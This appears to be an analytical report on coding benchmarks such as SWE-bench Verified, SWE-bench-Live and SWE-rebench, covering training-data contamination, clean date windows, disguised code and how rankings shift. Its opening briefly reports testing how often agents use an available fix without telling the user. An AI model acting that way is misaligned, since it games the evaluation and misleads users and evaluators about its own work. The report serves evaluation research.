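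Premise 1 also covers only training, but an agent can still find the answer to a new issue during the run. Anthropic tests how often its models use an available answer, such as a fix in a newer version of the software, without telling the user. It reports that Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by leaving a gap of several months after the stated cutoff, checking when the pull request first appeared, and keeping the fix out of the agent's environment. It is harder to ensure that premise 2 holds.

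### Whether new and old issues are alike

Users tend to find a project's obvious bugs early, so the bugs left in a mature project may be more obscure or involve more of the code. A live benchmark also picks up young projects, where easy bugs may still be common. These two effects shift the difficulty of the issues in opposite directions, and their balance can differ from one batch to the next.

A model can also score lower on new issues because libraries have changed since it was trained, even if it memorized nothing. For example, a model that learned Python before NumPy 2 came out may fail a recent issue by calling functions that the new version has dropped. This weakness matters to anyone who wants help with current code, but it doesn't mean that the score on old issues is inflated.

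Developers also now write more of their issues and fixes with AI, and AI systems take part in reviewing them. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of code review, excludes pull requests where AI wrote more than 30% of the comments. It identifies these comments by checking for 19 known AI reviewing accounts and for typical features of AI-written text. An issue written with AI may be more complete than a hurried human report, or it may contain a confident but wrong diagnosis. If a model wrote the gold patch, another model may be more likely to use the same function names and so pass a narrow test. That would raise scores on new issues and hide some of the inflation on old ones.

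A model's score can differ between batches of issues even when it can't have seen any of them in training. Badertdinov and colleagues ran the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 on issues from January 2025 and on issues from March and April 2025. The model resolved 19.1% of the first batch and 21.9% of the second. Both batches are newer than the model, so contamination can't explain the difference, which is small enough to be chance.

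Larger differences can be misleading too. In *ChainSWE*, seven models resolved an average of 65.9% of the issues that were more than four years older than the model, but 46.7% of those from the year before its release. Remembering old fixes would produce a gap like this, but the effect of age is mixed up with the effect of the dataset each issue came from. Jin and colleagues used several datasets, and the models resolved an average of 74.4% of the issues from SWE-rebench and 41.4% of those from SWE-bench-Live, which includes only issues from 2024 onwards. Every issue also predates the release of every model, so even the newest group may have been in the training data.

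*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found the opposite for compiler bugs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs in the LLVM compiler project that developers fixed after the models' release than on bugs fixed earlier. The paper concludes that leaked answers had little effect, but notes that the newer group had few medium and hard bugs. This difference in difficulty could have hidden some inflation in the scores on older bugs. Passing the tests was also not a reliable sign of success, because experts rejected every passing patch from one of the two scaffolds.

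### Which months are clean for two models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of both Claude Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge and its training data. Anthropic doesn't give a day, so the safe choice is to treat all of June as seen. If a benchmark added 50 issues in every month from January to November 2026, each reported and fixed within the same month, 350 of them would be newer than GPT-6 Astra's cutoff and 250 would be newer than Claude Fable 5.1's.

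| Month of issue and fix | Clean for GPT-6 Astra | Clean for Claude Fable 5.1 | Clean for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | No | No | No |
| May and June | Yes | No | No |
| July to November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of clean issues | 350 | 250 | 250 |

A fair comparison of the two models can use only issues from July onward, after the later of the two cutoffs. If a third model had a cutoff in September, only the 100 issues from October and November would be newer than all three models' training data.

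The clean window shrinks whenever a new model has a later cutoff, because some issues that were newer than its predecessor's training data are not newer than its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as that model's cutoff. Fable 5.1 has a June cutoff, so the 250 issues from February to June are unusable for testing it. The window grows again as the benchmark adds issues, until a model with a later cutoff is released. A new model doesn't always have a later cutoff, and according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has the same one as Fable 5.1.

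Real benchmarks have fewer clean issues than this imaginary one. Andriushchenko published SWE-rebench's 860 Python instances on 25 June 2026, so none of them is clean for Fable 5.1. SWE-bench-Live's frozen splits and the Python issues it had collected by August 2025 are too old to be clean for either model.

The issues from May and June fall after GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff but before Fable 5.1's, so GPT-6 Astra's scores can help show whether the later issues are harder. Suppose GPT-6 Astra scores 3 points lower on the issues from July to November than on those from May and June. Exposure in training can't explain that drop, because both groups are new to the model. If Fable 5.1 drops by 8 points, the extra 5 points are a rough estimate of how much exposure inflated its score on the May and June issues.

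This calculation assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally. It also needs many more issues, because with 100 issues and a score near 60%, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the effect. A suitable comparison model for SWE-bench Verified is hard to find. The model's training data would have to end before developers fixed the issues, but half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and models that old can resolve hardly any of them.

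### Three dates, three windows

In the example, developers reported and fixed each issue in the same month. When these dates are further apart, the choice of date matters. Zhang and colleagues select issues for SWE-bench-Live by the date someone filed them. Kumar recommends using pull requests that developers merged after the model's cutoff. SWE-rebench compares the dates of issues and pull requests with the model's release date, which for Fable 5.1 was 1 September 2026. Here is how three made-up issues would count for that model:

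| Issue filed | Fix merged | New by merge date | New by issue date | New by release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 10 July | Yes | No | No |
| 5 July | 15 July | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 September | 20 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The merge date gives the widest window but the least protection against contamination. In the first row, the issue thread and even the pull request could have reached the training data before the end of June. Using the issue date avoids this when the report comes before the fix, as it usually does. The model's release date is the safest because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out, the training data can't extend beyond it.

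Testers who use the safer release-date rule have to wait for clean issues. On the day Fable 5.1 was released, it had none under that rule, but two months of them under the cutoff rule. By the time enough issues have appeared after a model's release, a newer model may already be out.

### What a score on new issues leaves out

A high score on issues from after the training cutoff shows that an agent can fix bugs whose solutions it hasn't memorized, but not how well it would do on private code. Even when an issue from a popular public project is new, the model may have learned an earlier version of the code, along with discussions and tutorials about it. Epoch AI raises the same concern about models' familiarity with the code in Verified. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) instead uses newly written tasks in unfamiliar codebases.

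Fixing issues is also only one part of a developer's work, and a score for writing patches doesn't measure how well a model finds mistakes in someone else's patch. Kumar asked eight models to review 350 pull requests. When shown only the changes and a summary, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. These percentages aren't comparable with resolved rates, and the models could have found real problems that the reviewers missed.

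Issue benchmarks also give the agent a clean copy of the project each time, whereas developers have to build on their earlier changes. Jin and colleagues tested agents on sequences of related issues. The agents resolved an average of 58.9% of the issues when the developers' own fixes for the earlier issues were in place, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier patches. In one sequence from dataclasses-jsonschema, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to the second issue by adding a script that reproduced the bug, without changing the library itself. It could resolve the third issue when it started from the developers' code, but not when it started from its own.

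## What explains the gap between Verified and Live scores

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, a general-purpose open-source scaffold, on both benchmarks with the same settings and a limit of 60 steps per issue. It resolved 216 of the 500 older issues in SWE-bench Verified (43.20%) and about 254 of the 1,319 recent issues in SWE-bench-Live (19.25%). Some systems on the public leaderboard had already passed 60% on Verified, but many of them made several attempts at each issue or took far more steps, so 43.20% is the fair figure to compare with the Live score.

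The gap of 24 percentage points is nearly ten times its standard error, so it isn't chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that agents had become overfitted to SWE-bench. But the two sets of issues differ in much more than age, and several things could have contributed to the gap:

- The model may remember the fixes to the Verified issues.
- It may know the 12 projects in Verified better than most of the 93 in Live.
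- The fixes in Live may be larger.
- Nobody had screened the Live issues for vague descriptions or unfair tests.
- Faults in the automatically built environments may have made correct patches fail.

### Newer pairs of scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and Zhang and colleagues reran only this agent on Verified. Later results show that other models also have a gap. The newer pairs in this table take their recent issues from SWE-rebench instead of SWE-bench-Live.

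| Model | Verified | Recent issues | Gap in points | Date of recent issues | Same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.20% | 19.25% | 24.0 | January 2024 to April 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | March and April 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 56.5% | 17.7 | December 2025 edition | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 65.3% | 15.5 | January and February 2026 | No |
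| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% | 29.5 | March 2026 edition | Yes |

The DeepSeek scores come from Badertdinov and colleagues, who ran seven open models on both benchmarks. All seven did worse on the recent issues, by 1.7 to 18.4 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table compares the Verified score in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* with the one on SWE-rebench's leaderboard. For Claude Opus 4.6, it compares Anthropic's Verified score with a SWE-rebench score reported by AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Differences between scaffolds could account for several points of either model's gap.

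The newest pair of scores from a single scaffold comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.4-mini. The gap between them is the largest in the table, but because the experiments included only 110 recent issues, the true gap could easily be 8 points larger or smaller.

The strongest models have almost no room left to improve on Verified. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% and two other models above 96%. The gap for such models will depend almost entirely on how hard Live's recent issues are.

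### Larger fixes

Success on Live depends heavily on the size of the fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the issues whose gold patch changes fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved fewer than 10% of those whose gold patch changes more than 100 lines or at least three files, and none of those whose gold patch changes seven or more files.

Live also has larger fixes. Its median gold patch changes 24 lines across two files, while the median in the original SWE-bench changes about 15 lines in a single function. Zhang and colleagues don't report sizes for Verified, but its fixes are probably even smaller than the original's, because the selection removed most of the fixes that reviewers expected to take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes many Verified problems as relatively trivial.

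Patch size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If Verified consisted entirely of one-file fixes under five lines, and the agent resolved them at the same rate as on Live, the agent would score 48%. That is only 5 points above its actual score, and Verified has plenty of larger fixes. If, for illustration, 40% of Verified were such small fixes and the agent resolved 25% of the rest, it would score about 34%, and size would explain 15 of the 24 points. Zhang and colleagues could replace these two assumptions with real numbers by breaking down their Verified results by patch size, as they did for Live.

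Patch size is also a crude measure of difficulty. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a patch that changes many files may repeat one simple edit, while a one-file patch may address an issue that nobody could understand.

### Familiar projects

Verified draws on 12 well-known projects, and a model may know these better than other projects. This can be tested on Live, which includes recent issues from eight of the 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 22.96% of the 216 Live issues from those eight projects and 18.89% of the 1,103 from the rest.

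The difference is 4.07 points, and its standard error is

√(0.2296 × 0.7704 ÷ 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 ÷ 1,103) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The difference is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five. Even this understates the uncertainty, because issues from the same project tend to resemble one another, and matplotlib and pylint supply 142 of the 216.

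The small difference understates this result, however, because the familiar projects are also larger. They average 744 files, compared with 383 for the others, and the agent rarely resolved more than 5% of the issues in projects with more than 500 files. Four of the familiar projects (pylint, matplotlib, Sphinx and SymPy) are above that size, and they supply 183 of the 216 issues. The agent resolved about 50 of the 216. Even if those included all 33 issues from the four smaller projects, it still resolved about 17 of the 183, or 9%.

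The agent did better in these large projects than their size would predict. Familiarity would explain this, but so would smaller fixes or clearer bug reports, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two groups on either.

Either way, the agent's familiarity with the projects can't explain most of the gap. The agent still scored 20 points lower on Live's recent issues from the SWE-bench projects than on Verified. The comparison isn't exact because the mix of projects differs. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, which Live doesn't include, while matplotlib supplies 39% of Live's issues from the SWE-bench projects and only 7% of Verified.

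### No trend by date

If having seen a fix helps a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have done better on Live issues from early 2024 than on those from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested the version dated 19 February 2025. Its training data must end before that, probably in late 2024, so most fixes from 2024 were public in time for training, unlike most of those from 2025.

The scores show no such decline. The resolved rate dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues also found little change over a shorter period. Of the 13 entries they tested on both the January issues and the March–April issues, nine did slightly better on the later ones.

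*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that contamination has a limited effect, partly because the original SWE-bench paper found that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date". But the best model in the original paper's first round of tests, Claude 2, resolved only about 45 instances, spread over many years, so a substantial effect of date could have gone unnoticed.

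The Live result uses more data, roughly 250 issues per quarter. But the difference between two quarters still has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so noise could hide a real drop of 5 points.

A bigger problem is that a model may need to see a fix many times to remember it. When Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Django fix from 2019 had been spreading for years, while a fix from March 2024 had appeared in far fewer places. The flat trend is good evidence that brief exposure to recent fixes did little to improve this model's scores, but it doesn't rule out that the model remembered the much older fixes in Verified.

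### Unscreened issues and faulty environments

Nobody reviewed the first release of Live, and its automatic checks can't detect an unfair test, so some of its issues are probably close to impossible to resolve from their descriptions. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many.

Faulty environments probably matter less. Live includes an instance only if its gold patch passed the tests in repeated runs, which rules out environments where no fix can succeed. Live could still include tests that fail occasionally, but to explain the whole gap, those tests would have to fail on more than half of the agent's correct patches after the gold patch had passed every time.

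Live may also grade more strictly, because its instances typically have far more pass-to-pass tests. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks something elsewhere in the project is more likely to fail on Live than on Verified. This would lower the Live score even if the issues were no harder and the model had memorized nothing.

About 14% of the agent's patches on Live didn't apply to the code, so they failed before any test could run. If they had succeeded as often as the others, the score would have been 22.4% instead of 19.25%. The agent probably produced some patches that didn't apply on Verified too, so this explains 3 points of the gap at most.

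### Disguising the code

Comparisons between old and new issues mix the effects of age and difficulty. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen et al.) avoids this by testing models on the same Verified issues before and after disguising them, which involves rewording the issues, changing names, reordering code and rewriting the code near the bug.

A translation program shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back to the original names before running them, so the names change only in what the agent sees. For the reordered and rewritten code, Chen and colleagues ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that nothing else had broken. People also inspected 100 instances for each type of change. The scores are averages over three different disguises of each instance.

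| Version of Verified | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered code | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell more, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the model was tested only on the 300 instances with the strongest signs of recall. The drop would probably have been smaller on the full benchmark.

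Most of the drop comes from the new names. Rewriting the code near the bug should make it harder to apply a memorized patch unchanged, yet it lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. This suggests that the models benefited more from familiarity with the projects than from memorized fixes. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra steps in the disguised projects went into finding and examining code. Still, a model that has memorized a fix could adapt it to the rewritten code.

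The new names might also hurt a model that had never seen the project, because `LedgerSuite`, unlike `QuerySet`, doesn't suggest that the class has to do with database queries. An agent that names a new function in the style of the disguised names may also fail a narrow test that requires a name in the project's real style.

The control on 110 newer SWE-rebench issues can't rule this out. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 19 of them with or without the disguise, but a drop proportional to the one on Verified would be only four or five issues, and luck could hide a drop that small. In Badertdinov and colleagues' repeated runs on a similar number of SWE-rebench issues, a single DeepSeek-V3 run typically landed two or three issues above or below the model's average.

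The number of actions is more informative because it is measured on all 110 issues, not just the 19 successes. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the new issues, which it couldn't have seen. Part of the difference could come from the projects' size, since strange names are a bigger obstacle in a project with thousands of files than in a small library.

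Another test suggests that the disguise removes more than the benefit of remembering fixes. Chen and colleagues asked models 144 questions about how the code works in Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, none of which is in SWE-bench. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hardly changed. Remembering SWE-bench fixes couldn't have helped with these questions, so GPT-5.4-mini must have lost the benefit of either its general knowledge of the projects or meaningful names, which help any reader.

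The most useful result for explaining the gap between old and new issues is that GPT-5.4-mini still resolved 35.6% of the disguised version of Verified, about twice its score on the new issues. The disguise removed 11.2 points of a 29.5-point gap and left 18.3. Some of the remaining gap may still come from memory, because the reworded issues describe the same bugs and a model could recognize them. But some of the 11.2-point drop may have nothing to do with memory, so the experiment doesn't set a firm upper or lower limit on how much of the gap memory explains.

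### An earlier test on newer issues

In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues' *SWE-Bench+* compared old issues from the SWE-bench projects with 548 new ones from the same projects, excluding Django. The new issues date from November 2023 to August 2024, after the cutoffs of all the models tested. Neither set had been through the kind of review that produced Verified, although Aleithan and colleagues removed new issues that gave away the solution.

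GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold scored 12.47% on the original SWE-bench. This fell to 3.97% when Aleithan and colleagues counted only patches that they judged correct and that didn't benefit from a solution in the issue or its comments. By the same count, the score on the new issues was 0.55%.

The rate fell sevenfold to 0.55%, but that is only three of 548 issues. At the old rate the agent would have resolved about 22, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the size of the drop depends on which passing patches the researchers accepted. If every patch that passed the tests counts, the agent resolved either 20 (3.6%) or 32 (5.8%) of the new issues. There are two possible counts because the categories in the paper's table don't add up to its printed total. The drop from 12.47% would then be two- to threefold.

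The results for the other systems are harder to interpret. AutoCodeRover, another scaffold, seems to fall from 18.83% to 3.83% with GPT-4o, but the first figure counts every patch that passed the tests, while the second counts only those the researchers judged correct. A simple search-based system with GPT-3.5 rises from 0.17% to 0.55%, despite the stricter standard for the new issues. So the experiment offers some evidence that old issues are easier for reasons other than human screening, but it doesn't show how much easier.

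### How much of the gap is memory

Memorization of old fixes is a plausible main cause because the gap remains when the projects stay roughly the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower on recent issues from SWE-bench projects than on Verified, and GPT-4 also did much worse on new issues from those projects in 2024. Recall tests show that models know some of the old fixes. Live issues didn't get harder between early 2024 and early 2025, so there is no sign that issues get steadily harder with time. Most Verified issues come from large projects, where the agent usually did worse, so project size should have lowered its Verified score.

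*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination on recent agents. Excluding the cases it considers contaminated lowered the scores of the top ten submissions on Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value. The same proportional fall would lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 5 points. On issues that reviewers expected to take one to four hours, all ten submissions lost more than 20%. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as the problems get harder. That is reasonable, but Verified has only about 42 of these one-to-four-hour issues, so a few exclusions can make a large difference.

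The best argument that difficulty and screening help explain the gap is that scores are also higher on Verified than on the original SWE-bench. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on Verified, and SWE-agent with GPT-4 rose from 12.47% to 22.4%. Both sets contain old issues from the same 12 projects, and models can name the faulty file about equally often in either, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the increase. Most of it must come from choosing issues with clearer descriptions, fairer tests and quicker fixes.

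This selection multiplied GPT-4o's score by 2.1 and GPT-4's by 1.8. If a similar selection from Live had the same effect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would rise from 19.25% to between 35% and 40%. Other causes, including memory, would then explain only 3 to 9 points of the gap. This assumes that reviewers would find about as many problems in Live as in SWE-bench, and that a stronger model would benefit as much as GPT-4o and GPT-4 did.

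Low scores also occur on static benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues mention that the best score on Multi-SWE-bench, a fixed set of issues in several languages, was 19.32%. In September 2025, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, while the best reported score on Verified was about 75%. The fixes for Pro's tasks were public, like those for Verified, but models seem to remember them less well. Pro's tasks are also larger, though the agents received extra details about the requirements.

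Unfair tasks could account for much of the gap for newer models too. Flaws would explain all of Claude Opus 4.6's 15.5-point gap if they made an extra 19% of the SWE-rebench issues impossible for it to resolve, and it did as well on the rest as on Verified. That share seems plausible, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. On the cleaned version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resolved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the 642 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Strong agents evidently fail few tasks once the broken ones are removed, although the cleaning may have removed difficult tasks as well.

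Difficulty and screening probably explain more than half of the 24-point gap. Selecting the Verified instances roughly doubled scores without changing the age of the issues, and no measurement of memory or familiarity shows an effect that large on the full benchmark. Memory and familiarity together could still account for 5 to 10 points, which is roughly what the disguise experiment and *BenchChecker* suggest for other models.

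The causes also overlap, so their effects don't have to add up to the 24-point gap. A model that remembers a fix gains most on issues with unfair tests. When reviewers remove those issues, they reduce both the number of impossible tasks and the advantage of remembering the answer.

None of these experiments cleanly separates remembering a fix from knowing the project, or the effect of unclear issues from that of large fixes. A better test would run the same agent on a random sample of the original SWE-bench and on Live issues from the same projects with similar patch sizes, with no human screening of either group. If the agent still scored 20 points higher on the old issues, memory would be the most likely explanation. A difference of 5 points would mean that most of the original gap came from how people chose the Verified instances.

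## How rankings change when fresh issues replace old ones

Contamination distorts a ranking only when it raises some models' scores more than others'. If every model scores 20 points lower on recent issues than on Verified, their order stays the same, and Verified is still useful for choosing the best one.

Contamination seems to raise scores by fairly similar amounts near the top of the Verified leaderboard. Seven of the top ten submissions that *BenchChecker* examined use Claude 4 models, and excluding the contaminated tasks lowered their scores by 8% to 11% of the original value. For an agent scoring 78%, that is 6 to 9 points. Differences within that range could reorder agents two points apart, but not ten. Because all seven agents use the same model family, these results don't show whether models from other companies gain as much.

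An agent can also stay near the top of the rankings when its score falls sharply. In 2025, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading agent on Verified and came first in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the recent issues in SWE-bench-Live, where it scored less than half as high.

### Measuring a change of order

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. For each model, take the difference d between its rank on one benchmark and its rank on the other. With n models,

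rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose four models score 80%, 75%, 70% and 65% on old issues, and 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% on new ones. Each model keeps its rank, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1 despite the 20-point fall. If the top two models swap places on the new issues, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. A completely reversed ranking gives −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

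The measure does not reflect the size of the gaps between models, so a swap between two models separated by one task counts as much as a swap between two separated by 50.

### Eight models on old and new issues

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, its command-line scaffold. Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that every model got the same prompt and that the scores weren't reported by the models' own developers. Eight of the top ten models also have a SWE-rebench score for issues from that month. The Verified scores below come from gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), and the others come from SWE-rebench.

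| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench | Rank on Verified | Rank on SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% | 1= | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 1= | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% | 4= | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% | 4= | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 60.0% | 6 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.0% | 60.9% | 8 | 4 |

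(Willison's description of the chart gives the last three models slightly higher Verified scores, apparently because the labels slipped by one bar. This hardly affects the comparison.)

Every model scores lower on the new issues, and the order changes a great deal. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.24, with tied models given their average rank. The two models that tie for first on Verified come last on SWE-rebench, and DeepSeek V3.2 moves up from eighth to fourth.

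Eight models are too few to conclude that Verified scores are unrelated to performance on new issues. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. The weak correlation also depends almost entirely on Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5; among the other six models, it is 0.81.

The eight models are also close on Verified, with only 5.8 points between first and last. Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified, also from mini-SWE-agent, include 19 of the models in SWE-rebench's February table, with scores from 33.6% to 78.8%. For these 19, the correlation is 0.55. Verified therefore helps distinguish strong models from weak ones on recent issues, even if it can't rank the strongest.

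### The order changes on the same old issues too

Vals AI and the SWE-bench team tested the same eight models on the same issues and in the same scaffold, though not always with the same version or settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored four points higher than MiniMax M2.5 in Vals AI's tests but 0.2 points lower in the SWE-bench team's. Across the eight models, the correlation with SWE-rebench is −0.24 using the SWE-bench team's scores and 0.32 using Vals AI's.

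Changing the scaffold can disrupt the order even more. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the following scores for six models:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
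| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second with SWE-agent and last with mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3-Coder-Next goes from last to second. The correlation between those two columns is about −0.1, nearly as low as the one between Verified and SWE-rebench, even though both columns cover the same issues.

Stricter tests also change the rankings. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 Verified instances, scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and four of the top five agents changed rank significantly.

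### Two sets of new issues can disagree

If Verified's ranking is misleading because models have memorized its fixes, the rankings from two sets of new issues should match each other more closely than either matches Verified's. Eight models appear in Vals AI's list and in SWE-rebench's tables for both December 2025 and February 2026.

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, December | SWE-rebench, February |
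|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 59.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6% | 48.5% | 60.9% |
| Devstral 2 | 62.8% | 36.6% | 48.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 40.5% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 22.7% | 33.3% |

The Verified ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on December's new issues and 0.64 with the ranking on February's. The December and February rankings have a correlation of only 0.57 with each other. There are too few models for the difference between 0.64 and 0.57 to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the two new sets agree on a ranking that shows Verified's to be wrong.

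### How much chance can change a score

A monthly set is a small sample of all the recent issues that a model might face. If a model's resolved rate is p and the set has n issues, the standard error from the choice of issues is about √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). For a model at 65% on 57 issues, that is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 57) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points.

At 80% on Verified's 500 issues, it is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

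The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's February score, about two standard errors on either side, runs from roughly 53% to 78% and includes 25 of the 34 scores in the table.

Running each model five times does little to narrow this interval. According to SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 resolved 34 of the 57 issues in all five runs, six in only some runs, and 17 in none. More runs would give better estimates for those six, but a different month would replace all 57 issues, so the standard error would be about 6 points even with unlimited runs.

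AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* overlooks this uncertainty. It reports that 1.3 points separate the top six models on Verified, compared with nearly six on SWE-rebench, and suggests that the difference reveals how some models got their scores. But six points on SWE-rebench is three or four issues, while 1.3 points on Verified is six or seven. We would expect a wider spread on such a small set even if no model had memorized anything.

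#### Comparing models issue by issue

The choice of issues matters less when two models attempt the same ones, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses only the issues on which the models get different results. If b is the number that only the first model resolves and c the number that only the second resolves, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

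√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If one model resolves 37 of 57 issues and another resolves 31, the gap is 10.5 points, close to the one between Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Treating the scores as independent samples gives a standard error of 9.1 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If the first model alone resolves seven issues and the second alone resolves one, the standard error falls to 4.8 points, and the gap is more than twice the standard error. If those counts are 13 and 7, the standard error is 7.7 points and the evidence is weak again.

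Leaderboard averages don't show which of these cases applies. To tell, readers need the result for each issue, which Stanford's AIMS lab provides for 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified.

Paired comparison can't separate agents that are almost equal. The two leading entries that Liu and colleagues analysed each resolve 396 Verified instances, and six more are within 14 instances of them. Liu and colleagues compared 29 pairs of leading entries and couldn't tell which agent was better in any of them. An earlier study of other leaderboards had the same result for 11 of 40 pairs on one leaderboard and 4 of 9 on another.

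More issues would make the rankings more reliable. If two models get different results on 15% of issues, a set needs about 240 issues for a 5-point lead to equal two standard errors. SWE-rebench's monthly sets have about 50 issues, and its spring batch had 110.

### Scores from different months

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on SWE-rebench's January issues, according to AI-Radar, and 65.3% on February's. The model was the same, so the 13.6-point rise can't mean it improved.

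AI-Radar's January scores and those in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* together give nine models with results for both months. All nine scored higher in February, by 12.9 to 20.7 points. Their order changed much less, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two months.

SWE-rebench's method changes in February, which included removing the 80-step limit, could also have raised scores. Removing the limit probably accounts for only part of the rise. When the team doubled the limit for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in 2025, the model's score rose by just two points, from 36.3% to 38.3%.

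The February issues may also have been easier. With 48 issues in January and 57 in February, the standard error of the difference for Opus 4.6 is nearly 10 points, so the choice of issues alone could produce a rise this large. An easier set would also raise most models' scores together. A fair month-to-month comparison would require running the same models on both sets with the same method.

### Which changes suggest contamination

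The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on Verified are too close to interpret. Opus 4.5 was 1.2 points ahead in the SWE-bench team's run and 1.8 points behind in Vals AI's.

Opus 4.5's changes on SWE-rebench are larger. The model, released in November 2025, led on the December issues with 63.3%, then scored 43.8% on the January issues, behind the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 at 47.1%. Both sets are newer than the model, so the change must come from the mix of issues, the set-up or chance rather than contamination.

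Gemini 3 Flash has the largest gap in the eight-model table, at 23.3 points. A change in the issues or the method explains this better than memorization of the Verified fixes. In December the model came third on SWE-rebench, much as its Verified score would predict. Its February result was poor, but over five runs it resolved 39 of the 57 issues at least once, compared with 40 for Opus 4.6, so it could fix nearly as many of the new issues but did so less reliably.

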